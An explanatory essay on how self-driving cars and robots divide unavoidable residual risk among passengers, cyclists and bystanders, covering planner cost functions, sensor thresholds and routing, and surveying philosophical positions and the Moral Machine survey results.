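# How self-driving cars and robots share out the risk they cannot remove

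## What residual risk is and where a machine divides it

The makers of a self-driving car can lower the chance that it hurts somebody, but they cannot lower it to zero. Engineers call the risk that is left the residual risk. FAME's *Residual risk* (2024), an entry in a glossary of automated-driving terms, defines it as the risk that remains once safety measures are in place, and takes the definition from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. That standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), sets requirements for avoiding "unreasonable residual risk" rather than all residual risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that a risk is "unreasonable" in this sense if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context.

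The people in and around a machine seldom bear equal shares of its residual risk. Risk allocation is how that risk is divided among them, whether or not anyone chose the division. A risk transfer is a change in design or behaviour that lowers one party's risk and raises another's.

A car driving between a cyclist and a lorry divides residual risk through its position in the lane. The example comes from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan), and *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) spells out who gains and who loses. If the car moves towards the cyclist, the cyclist's risk goes up and the occupants' risk goes down. If it moves towards the lorry, the occupants take on more risk, because the car would come off worse in a collision with a much heavier vehicle. A single pass may end without contact, but over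 millions of passes a difference of a few centimetres leads to injuries on one side or the other.

### Why the risk cannot reach zero

A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in the half-second that its software and brakes might need to respond, and then needs another 14 metres to stop at a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If a child steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 32 km/h when it reaches her. At 30 km/h, the same car would stop in about 9 metres. Better software can shorten the half-second delay, but the rest of the stopping distance depends on physics and the chosen speed.

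No sensor could have found the child behind the van in time. Koopman and Widen list the ordinary limits of sensors: their range is finite, some radar pulses never produce a return, and objects block the view of other objects. Because somebody may emerge from a hidden area, Geisslinger and colleagues assign a slightly higher collision probability to paths that run close to one, and they note that the car may need to change its speed. The movements of people in full view are uncertain too. A cyclist may swerve round a pothole that the car's software has no information about.

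If a car's planner (the software that chooses a machine's path and speed) rejected every path with any chance of a collision, the car would hardly move. This is why Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that driving on roads means accepting some residual risk. Roboticists call this failure the freezing robot problem. In the original definition, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), the surroundings become so complex that "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Frozone* (2020) describes ground robots that halt or oscillate indefinitely among pedestrians because their collision-avoidance software rejects every possible velocity.

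A robot can freeze in a crowd because its caution about each person adds up. Its software marks off everywhere each nearby person might be in the next few seconds, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that in a dense crowd these areas join up and block every way through. Even if the robot knew each person's path perfectly, it could stay stuck if its software had no model of how people and robots make way for each other. The same caution can slow a machine well before it stops it, as when an automated car creeps across a junction. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not actually freeze until the density reached 0.55.

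Standing still also carries risk. In San Francisco, driverless taxis that met a situation they could not handle sometimes stopped where they were to avoid a crash, and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman and Widen report that the city counted at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders, and that the fire department later put the figure at 74. None of the cases definitively led to anyone being harmed. But delaying a fire engine puts the people waiting for it at risk, and they may be streets away from the car.

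### Probability times harm

To say who carries how much, one needs a quantity. The usual one is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm to expect from it, for a named person or group:

$$R = p \times H$$

Geisslinger and colleagues write both factors as functions of the car's path, since the path affects how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. They rate harm from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst).

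Estimating $H$ sounds hopeless, because the car does not know who is wearing a seat belt or how frail a pedestrian is. The 2022 planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp works from the change of speed that a collision forces on each party, which depends on the other party's share of the combined mass:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B} \times \text{(speed of A relative to B)}$$

It then converts that change into a probability of serious injury, using one curve for people inside vehicles and another for vulnerable road users, who have no vehicle body around them. Both curves were fitted to American crash records. The mass term explains most of the lane case. A 1.5-tonne car that collides with a 40-tonne lorry takes about 96 per cent of the speed change, and a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle takes about 94 per cent in a collision with the same car. But the car's occupants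 have a steel shell and airbags, which the cyclist lacks.

Now some invented numbers. Suppose a collision with the cyclist means harm of 0.8 to the cyclist, and a collision with the lorry means harm of 0.3 to the car's one occupant, and ignore the smaller harms to everybody else. Per million passes:

| Position of the car | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Sum |
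|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Nearer the cyclist | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Nearer the lorry | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The car has four collisions per million passes in all three positions, so a company that counted only crashes would see no difference between them, although the cyclist's risk triples from the best to the worst. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns more generally that a system tuned for the fewest crashes could simply shift exposure from the people in the vehicle to vulnerable road users.

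Multiplying probability by harm also assigns the same risk to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm 0.01 and a one-in-100,000 chance of harm 1. Whether the two should count equally is part of the dispute over how to divide risk fairly.

### From the sensor to the choice of streets

In a self-driving car's software, perception turns sensor signals into a list of objects, prediction then estimates where each object will go, and the planner picks a path. Company staff set the operating policy, which covers speeds, routes and hours. Each of these can move risk from one person to another.

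In perception, a detector gives every possible object a confidence score, and engineers set a threshold below which the software discards it. If the cyclist scores 0.45 at dusk and the threshold is 0.5, the planner receives a lane with a lorry on one side and empty road on the other, so it steers away from the lorry and towards the cyclist. A threshold of 0.4 would keep the cyclist, but it would also keep more shadows and plastic bags, and each time the car brakes for one of those, its passengers and the driver behind bear the risk. Even a single threshold exposes some groups of people to more risk than others, because detectors miss them more often.

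Prediction also affects how a machine divides risk, though the numbers are less visible. The 2022 planner uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread around it. A wide spread around the cyclist raises the computed chance of a collision, so the car leaves the cyclist more room and moves closer to the lorry. A narrow spread has the opposite effect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses a worst case instead of probabilities. Its safe sideways gap assumes that two cars accelerate towards each other for a set response time, then brake until they stop moving sideways, with a minimum gap still between them. If two road users start with no sideways speed, accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at 1, a response time of half a second adds 19 centimetres to the minimum gap. A full second adds 75 centimetres,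 four times as much, because the distance grows with the square of the response time. If engineers apply the longer time to the car and the cyclist, the extra 56 centimetres come out of the gap to the lorry.

Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, partly because one may see the other much better, as Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Most planners do not account for this. A car that overtakes through another vehicle's blind spot and cuts in may have correctly calculated that its own risk is low, but the people in the slower vehicle did not have that information. Minimising risk as the car's own sensors measure it can therefore leave others worse off.

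The planner calculates this trade explicitly. It generates many candidate paths, scores each with a formula called the cost function, and takes the path with the lowest score. In the 2022 design the score adds up terms for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, and the software repeats the process at every time step. For the lane case, let the score be the cyclist's risk plus $w$ times the occupant's risk. With $w = 1$ the position nearer the lorry has the lowest score, 1.7. With $w = 4$ the scores are 4.0 for the middle, 3.6 nearer the cyclist and 4.4 nearer the lorry, so the car moves towards the cyclist. The switch comes at a weight of about 2.7, and neither the cyclist nor the passenger can tell whether the manufacturer chose a weight above or below that.

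A patent granted to Google, Dolgov and Urmson's *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (2013), shows how such weights could work in practice. It describes a car that leaves extra room beside lorries, because they tend to wobble, and beside cyclists and pedestrians, because hitting them has worse consequences. The gap to a pedestrian can be a hard limit, while the car may give up the gap to a guard rail or a small car. Where the road is too narrow for both gaps, the software may give up one, drive down the middle and keep neither, or rank them by type of object. With a lorry on one side and a small car on the other, it drives nearer the small car. Between a lorry and a cyclist, the patent's two reasons for leaving extra room would conflict. Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) cited a later patent by the same inventors as a design that minimises the car's own exposure, but the 2013 patent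 is less one-sided. It describes what a car might do and is not evidence of what Google's cars did.

Operating policy divides risk before the car encounters anyone. Speed is the clearest example. A car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h, and Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp observe that a speed limit is already an implicit decision about how much risk to accept in return for traffic flow. Driving well below the limit reduces the risk to cyclists but may expose the car's own occupants to faster traffic from behind. Operating hours also affect risk. A fleet that runs only at night meets fewer pedestrians, but its cameras have more trouble detecting them.

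The choice of route also divides risk. If a company stops sending its cars down the street with the lorry and the cyclist, risk falls there and rises on whichever street the cars use instead. *Toward Crowd-Sensitive Path Planning* (2017) describes a mobile robot that learns where crowds tend to form and plans around them. In simulation, the robot arrived sooner and risked fewer collisions than with a standard route-finding method. The total risk fell, but a person who keeps to the quiet corridors would now meet the robot more often.

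In San Francisco, 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district that is also among the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. Koopman and Widen presume that the companies kept testing there because it is downtown. Eleven is a small count, and without mileage figures nobody can tell whether the cars did worse in the Tenderloin or just drove there a lot, though the distinction matters little to a resident waiting for an ambulance.

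### Whether anyone chose the division

Some allocations are deliberate. If a team sets $w = 1$ because it believes a cyclist's injury counts as much as a passenger's, it has chosen how to divide the risk and could defend that choice. The hard limit around pedestrians in the Google patent is deliberate in the same way.

Probably more often, the division follows from a number that somebody chose for another reason. Engineers set the response time to suit the brakes, and the detection threshold to keep the car from braking at shadows. Dolgov and Urmson suggest that the car could look up how much room to leave at its sides in a database of observed human driving. The car would then give cyclists as much or as little room as human drivers usually do, and an engineer could explain this setting, like the others, without mentioning the cyclist's share of the risk.

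Some allocations of risk go unnoticed for a while. Car makers did not intend to endanger pedestrians with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles. Studies later found that the bars raised the risk to vulnerable road users, and the European Union banned them, as Geisslinger and colleagues recount. A skewed setting in a planner is harder to see than a bull bar, and common safety practice does little to reveal it. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry tends to analyse and reduce hazards one at a time, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require companies to compare unrelated hazards or add up the net risk. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, does recommend adding up the risk, but the total does not show who bears it. For example, a car that stops when in doubt can do well in a review of crash hazards that doesn't consider whether it blocks a fire engine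 behind it.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe cars built only to avoid crashes as "implicit ethical agents" because their actions have ethical consequences, but nobody has encoded a way to arbitrate between harms. They write that such a car is dumbfounded when every path is likely to end in casualties. That seems right in the sense that the car has no principle for choosing, but it is misleading about the software, at least where the planner has a cost function, because the car still takes the path with the lowest score. That path favors somebody, and once an engineer has found out who, leaving the cost function unchanged is also a choice.

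The same is true of machines that don't use roads. A delivery robot that swings wide of a pushchair passes closer to the person on the other side of the pavement. A drone operator who routes flights away from a school sends them over somebody's garden. A factory arm that keeps clear of the worker loading it may pass nearer to the one cleaning behind it. The possible harm varies greatly between machines, since a small robot at walking pace carries a tiny fraction of a car's energy. But the settings that divide the risk are much the same: what the sensors discard, how much room the software allows for a person, and where the operator sends the machine.

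## Arguments over trading one person's risk for another's

Long before self-driving cars existed, philosophers debated, mostly through the trolley problem, whether anyone may make one person safer when doing so puts another at greater risk.

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described a trolley (a tram) whose brakes have failed. The driver can stay on a track where the trolley will kill five workmen, or steer onto another where it will kill one. Most people think he may steer, but most also think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he may kill the smaller number, but the surgeon would be killing one person to avoid letting five die. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter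 for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses the two cases to argue that harm cannot be the only thing that counts, because a rule that counted only harm would require the surgeon to operate.

Lawlor (2022) points out that the "problem" is, strictly, how to explain such pairs of judgements, not what to do in any one case. Writers on self-driving cars usually use the term for a single dilemma. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) starts from a version in which a child runs into the road near a tunnel and the car cannot stop in time. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

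### From certain deaths to small probabilities

Goodall thinks the dilemma is useful for testing a rule but a poor picture of driving. A real car has more than two options, and might swerve as far as it can without touching the wall in case the child gets partly clear. The outcomes are also hard to predict, partly because they depend on who is involved. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. The car's information about its surroundings is uncertain too. In one of Goodall's examples, the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run out if she is there, and a 98 per cent chance that the car's blind spot is clear. That makes a 63 per cent chance of a pedestrian in the road and a 2 per cent chance of a vehicle in the way of a lane change. Whether the car should change lanes also depends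 on how bad each collision would be.

He proposes borrowing from risk management, and takes an example from a patent granted to Google. A car is stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. It could see the light from the left lane, but moving there carries some risk. For each thing that could go wrong, the software multiplies a magnitude by a probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian who runs out has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, for a penalty of 1. A collision from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 per cent, for a penalty of 3. These figures are only illustrations, but anyone who programmed a car with them would be deciding that hitting one pedestrian is as bad as ten collisions from behind.

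The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could ever be in a trolley case. As Keeling summarises the argument, a car going slowly enough to choose whom to hit is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and a car going fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to choose. Himmelreich would rather discuss ordinary manoeuvres, and *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) uses the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic (in countries that drive on the right). The risk of one turn is negligible, but a company designing a whole fleet's behaviour can expect a significant number of injuries, which it could reduce by sending its cars round the block instead.

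In the 2015 figures that Goodall quotes, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30, so preventing one death is worth about 707,000 hours of travel time. On those values, a fleet that saved one passenger a minute on each of 42 million left turns could justify one extra death, even if the person who died was not one of those passengers.

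Keeling accepts that trolley cases may never happen but denies that this makes them irrelevant. He notes that ideal gases don't exist either, yet the ideal gas law describes how real gases behave under a broad range of conditions. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids hold that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling similarly replies that a planner that multiplies values by probabilities needs the values first, and idealised cases help to test them. This justifies using trolley cases to decide what counts as a bad outcome. It helps less with deciding whether a one-in-a-million chance of injury wrongs the person who bears it, because that question doesn't arise when death is certain.

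Bonnefon and colleagues connect the two kinds of case using the example of bull bars. The regulators who banned the bars could weigh the extra injuries to pedestrians without knowing who the victims would be. A company that sets its cars' lane position makes the same sort of choice, between more injured cyclists and more injured occupants. They call this a statistical trolley problem. The company also has months to decide, so it cannot excuse its choice on the grounds that nobody reasons well in a crash.

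The analogy isn't perfect, because the lone workman on Foot's track is certain to die if the driver steers toward him, while a person who accepts a slightly higher risk as a cyclist may get a lower one in return as a passenger the next day. Several of the positions below depend on whether this exchange really happens.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from tyre grip and the car's limited information that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, also wants braking as the default in a crash, since a swerving car may encounter people it has not detected and other drivers may react unpredictably. Braking may well be the right rule for emergencies, but a car also needs a position in its lane when nothing is going wrong. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The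 risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that everyday driving redistributes risk all the time, and that "hitting the brakes" does not get around the question of how to distribute it.

### Four paths past a cyclist

An invented example shows how the positions differ. A car with one passenger is about to pass a cyclist, with a lorry in the next lane and traffic behind. On path A the car stays in the middle of its lane, on path B it moves nearer the lorry, and on path D it moves nearer the cyclist. On path C it brakes hard, which would make a collision with the cyclist less severe but a light knock from behind much more likely. The probabilities are far higher than in real traffic to keep the numbers readable.

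| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Sum | Difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 × 0.2 = 0.0020 | 0.010 × 0.8 = 0.0080 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.030 × 0.2 = 0.0060 | 0.0075 × 0.8 = 0.0060 | 0.0120 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.060 × 0.15 = 0.0090 | 0.010 × 0.5 = 0.0050 | 0.0140 | 0.0040 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.0010 | 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.0120 | 0.0130 | 0.0110 | 0.8 |

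### Least total risk

A car that minimises the sum of the risks takes path A. The argument for this is that everybody's injuries count the same, so the car should aim for fewer and milder injuries overall. The economist John Harsanyi gave the idea a self-interested basis in the 1950s. Someone with an equal chance of being the passenger or the cyclist would face an average risk of 0.0050 on path A and 0.0060 on path B, and so would choose A. Goodall adds that the approach is practical, because software that sums risks always recommends some action, and investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and adjust it.

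In his own counterexample, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimised harm would always hit the one with the helmet, which many people would find unfair. He also gives a less dramatic example, the car in Dolgov and Urmson's patent, which keeps nearer to a small car than to a large truck, presumably because hitting the small car would be a milder collision. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group being asked. If a self-driving car also keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, because they do more damage in a crash, the extra collisions could fall on smaller, cheaper cars, and therefore on people with low incomes.

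One reply is to leave some facts out of the calculation. Goodall suggests that helmet use may be such a fact, and Geisslinger and colleagues' 2022 planner ignores age and gender. Ignoring helmets answers the objection about motorcyclists but somewhat increases total harm. The objection about the truck remains, because the planner cannot estimate harm without mass and speed. Goodall thinks the public might accept the lane position if the company explained how and why its software apportions risk. That is plausible, but explaining the policy to people would not mean they had consented to it.

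Keeling makes a different objection, that minimising total harm can demand too much. It would require a self-driving car to accelerate into a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, if that would save the crowd. The car would then be killing one person when it could have let others die. The objection seems weaker for lane positions, because the car itself puts the cyclist at some risk on each of the four paths. This makes the car more like Foot's driver than her surgeon.

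### Equal risk

Geisslinger and colleagues include equality in their planner because one person's risk can be exceptionally high even when the total risk is low. On path A, the cyclist bears 80 per cent of the risk. On path B, the two people each bear a risk of 0.0060, so neither can complain that the car put the other's safety first.

Suppose, though, that a fifth path gave both people a risk of 0.0200. It would be just as equal as B, so a car programmed only to equalize risk would choose it over A, even though both people would be worse off. The usual answer is to combine equality with another principle, and Geisslinger and colleagues combine several, arguing that no single one is enough. This rules out the fifth path. Whether B is better than A is less clear, since B triples the passenger's risk to cut the cyclist's by a quarter.

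Splitting risk equally also requires deciding whether to equalize it in each encounter or in total. A passenger takes a given trip once, but a cyclist may meet a hundred self-driving cars on the way to work. Even if the risk is equal in each encounter, the cyclist ends the day with far more risk than any one passenger, without the benefit of a ride.

### Protecting whoever would be worst off

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", where people do not know who they will turn out to be. He thought they would choose by maximin, taking the option whose worst outcome for anyone is least bad. Derek Leben turned this into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action, then takes the action whose lowest probability is highest.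 If two actions tie, it compares the next-lowest probabilities, and if all of them tie, it picks at random.

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post on Leben's article, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car slows but keeps going, each pedestrian's chance of survival drops from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance drops from 0.99 to 0.01. Because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, the car hits the pedestrians, but it would swerve if the two figures were swapped.

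An obvious objection is that four people will probably die to raise the worst-placed person's chance of survival by four percentage points. According to the post, Leben replies that the result looks less strange from behind a thick enough veil of ignorance, and that any rule followed consistently will sometimes give strange results. The second reply would excuse almost any rule, so his defence depends largely on the first. But a person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 79 per cent chance of surviving if the car swerves and 24 per cent if it keeps going. Leben assumes, following Rawls, that self-interested people would use maximin here. Someone who shares Harsanyi's view of choice under uncertainty would reject that assumption, and the algorithm with it.

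Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, also concludes that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. His 2019 paper adds the practical criticism that a car may not know how many people a collision would involve, so there is no obvious reason to assume that it knows each person's chance of survival. Leben also considered the worry that people might take fewer precautions because the car protects whoever is most likely to die, but he thought such dilemmas were too rare for people to benefit from doing so.

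In everyday driving, the path that maximin selects depends a good deal on whether the worst outcome is measured by harm or by risk. Geisslinger and colleagues apply maximin to harm, regardless of probability. The worst harm on path C is 0.5, against 0.8 on the other three, so the car takes C, even though C has the highest total risk and a 6 per cent chance of a collision for the passenger. It would still take C if the probabilities on path A fell to one in a billion. A car that applied maximin to risk instead would compare the larger of the two risks on each path (0.0080, 0.0060, 0.0090 and 0.0120) and take B, which has the lowest.

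Equality picks the same path, but for a different reason. If another path had a risk of 0.0010 for the passenger and 0.0055 for the cyclist, maximin on risk would favour it, because the worse-off person would face less risk than on B. A car that only equalised risk would stay with B. Leben's rule compares probabilities of survival, which already include the chance that no collision happens, so in ordinary traffic it would behave more like maximin on risk.

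### Less protection for those who created the danger

None of these principles takes account of how the danger arose. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021) that the origin of the danger matters a great deal. People who choose to travel by self-driving car when they have reasonable alternatives have voluntarily helped to create a risk, so other things being equal, the car should shift that risk from bystanders to its users.

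In the example, this means giving the passenger's risk less weight. The car takes path A if the passenger's risk counts for at least half as much as the cyclist's, path B if it counts for less than half but at least a third as much, and path C if it counts for less than a third as much.

A car can also give less weight to the risk of someone outside it who is responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce the weight of a road user who has broken the traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians who know that automated cars will stop from stepping out in front of them. If the cyclist has just run a red light and the car counts the cyclist's risk at less than a quarter of its full value, the car takes path D and passes closer. Hölzer finds it ethically questionable to settle a dilemma by weighing the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those whose unlawful behaviour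 caused it.

Giving less weight to someone's safety seems a harsh penalty for a traffic offence, and the sensors cannot distinguish recklessness from a brake failure. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the reduction reach 100 per cent, so the car always gives some weight to the offender's safety. Deciding who created a risk is harder. A commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard discusses guidelines that distinguish people "involved in the generation of mobility risks" from everyone else, and questions whether passengers are always involved. Kauppinen would say that they are, to a degree. But cyclists and lorry drivers also choose to travel, so the dispute is over how much each person contributes to the risk, which nobody has measured.

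### Passengers first

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a manager for driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that if a car can certainly save one person, it should save the person inside it. He argued that if the car sacrificed its passengers, no one could be sure what would happen afterwards to the people it was meant to spare. After an outcry, Daimler, then the parent company, said the quotation misrepresented its position, and that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

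A car that puts its passenger first takes path D. Von Hugo's argument doesn't really support this, because the car has already counted uncertainty about the cyclist in the probability, where it belongs. A better argument, which Keeling mentions, is that a manufacturer may have a special obligation to its passengers, as a doctor has to her patients. Another is based on people's preferences. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that people would themselves prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs, so a car that shares the risk more evenly might not sell, and any lives it could have saved would be lost.

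Path D, however, lowers the passenger's risk by 0.0010 compared with path A and raises the cyclist's by 0.0040. The philosopher Brian Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) that it is unfair for a company to systematically favour its own customers over people in other vehicles. He adds that the fair division of risk is plausibly quite different when the other party is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

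A defender could argue for only limited partiality. Human drivers may protect themselves to some extent, and Himmelreich agrees that people should sometimes be free to put their own interests first. But it is difficult to say how far that freedom extends, and a four-to-one exchange looks hard to justify on any account that gives the cyclist a say. Daimler's statement does not resolve the problem either. Even if a company refuses to weigh lives, a planner that scores risk gives each person's risk some weight, even if that weight is the same for everyone.

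### A duty of care set by traffic law

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, and his colleagues use traffic law to decide how an automated car should trade one person's risk for another's. Every driver already owes a duty of care to other road users, and the law spells out much of it in rules about who must yield and how much room to leave. They argue that an automated car should keep to those duties even when someone else has broken theirs. This approach is appealing because people on the road already expect to act by these rules, and no engineer has to decide whose life matters more.

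Lawlor reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that automated cars should not swerve to avoid someone in their path if doing so would put others at risk, even if the driver of Foot's runaway tram should steer towards one person to save five. Someone standing on a pavement relies on it being safe, and a car that mounts the kerb to reduce casualties takes that safety away from everyone who uses pavements.

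When duties conflict, the software needs an order of priority. Gerdes and Sarah Thornton proposed one in 2015, in which the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall shows that under a strict ranking, a car with a 1 per cent chance of escaping another vehicle by accelerating would accelerate, even if braking would lead to a much milder collision. Letting probability and severity count within each rank could fix this, but that means going back to adding up risks.

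The larger limitation is that the law leaves many choices open. If it requires a minimum gap to a cyclist and path D breaks it, D is ruled out. But A, B and C may all be legal, even though the passenger's risk differs among them by a factor of more than four and the cyclist's by more than half. A duty of care is therefore more convincing as a limit on the other principles than as a replacement for them.

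### Whether anyone may impose the risk

The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, though this right is not absolute. Exposing someone to risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This allows ordinary driving, since people who put each other at risk on the road also benefit from being able to travel.

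Goodall quotes seven questions from Hansson for examining a particular risk, including whether the exposed people benefit, whether they helped to decide, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker gains from others' exposure. On path A, the cyclist carries most of the risk, gets no ride, has probably never heard of the cost function and had no part in setting it, while the company earns a fare. Path A therefore does badly on these questions, even though it may have the lowest total.

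Whether it fails depends on the comparison. If automated cars make cycling safer than it was among human drivers, the cyclist gains from the system even on path A. If they mainly make taxi rides cheaper, a person who cycles everywhere and never takes a taxi gains very little. Hansson's criterion doesn't determine which of the four paths to take, and critics could fairly complain that an engineer needs a number. But it does let us judge a whole fleet partly by whether the people outside its cars are better off than they would be without it.

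Himmelreich focuses on who has the authority to decide, rather than on what the car should do. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, often for good reasons. Even if one theory were correct, that wouldn't entitle a company to impose it on everybody, just as a private firm could not ban meat if eating it were wrong. He also opposes leaving the decision to surveys, because people's preferences can be discriminatory. He asks companies to open such decisions to government regulation, the people affected or the wider public.

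Keeling replies that disagreement does not make the problem purely procedural. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and are widely accepted. The public could also agree on an immoral rule, and there would still be a reason to reject it. He grants that an acceptable rule needs broad support but denies that support is enough. Keeling and Himmelreich probably disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Himmelreich's 2020 essay asks for political philosophy in addition to moral philosophy.

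Himmelreich suggests letting passengers set at least some of the car's driving parameters, out of respect for their different values. This seems fine for the balance between speed and comfort, but it conflicts with his own concern about authority when the setting affects someone else's risk. A passenger whose setting moves the car from path A to path D raises the cyclist's risk by half, and the cyclist cannot change the setting.

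## Surveys of how people would divide the risk

If passengers could choose how their car divides risk, many would probably choose to protect themselves, even though they think a car should save as many people as it can. Bonnefon and colleagues found this split in six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each person 25 cents. Most of the questions were about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger.

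| Participants | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76 per cent said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian, or more? | 23 per cent approved for one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative, or one that would protect you both? | Medians of 19 and 50 out of 100 |
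| 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Medians of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying one |
| 376 | Should the law require such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise deaths, or if it doesn't? | Medians of 21 and 59 out of 100 |

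Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person has a reason to want an exception for their own car. A government could ban such exceptions, but the last two surveys suggest that people would dislike the law and put off buying self-driving cars, which could cause more deaths than the law prevents.

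The argument depends heavily on the answers about buying. In 2015 the participants were rating cars they could not buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 21 and 59 reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last. Passengers who hail a driverless taxi don't buy the car, so the company's willingness to adopt a rule may matter more than theirs.

### The Moral Machine

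The same three researchers then helped to build the Moral Machine, a website that put choices like these to anyone who visited it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors judged 13 crashes per session. In each crash, a car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The software varied nine things, including the number of characters in each group, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

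Awad and colleagues separated the nine factors by calculating how much more often visitors spared characters with a given feature than characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Because one group always died, the 49-percentage-point gap for age means that visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. They had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

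An average like this can hide disagreement among visitors. If half of them always spared the young and the other half ignored age, the gap would be 50 points, almost exactly the published figure. Such a split is hard to detect because visitors were forced to choose and could not answer that age should not count.

Awad and colleagues also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and several places under past or present French influence. The clusters differ mostly in how strongly people hold a preference. For example, the preference for sparing the young is weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents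 from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and respondents from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally.

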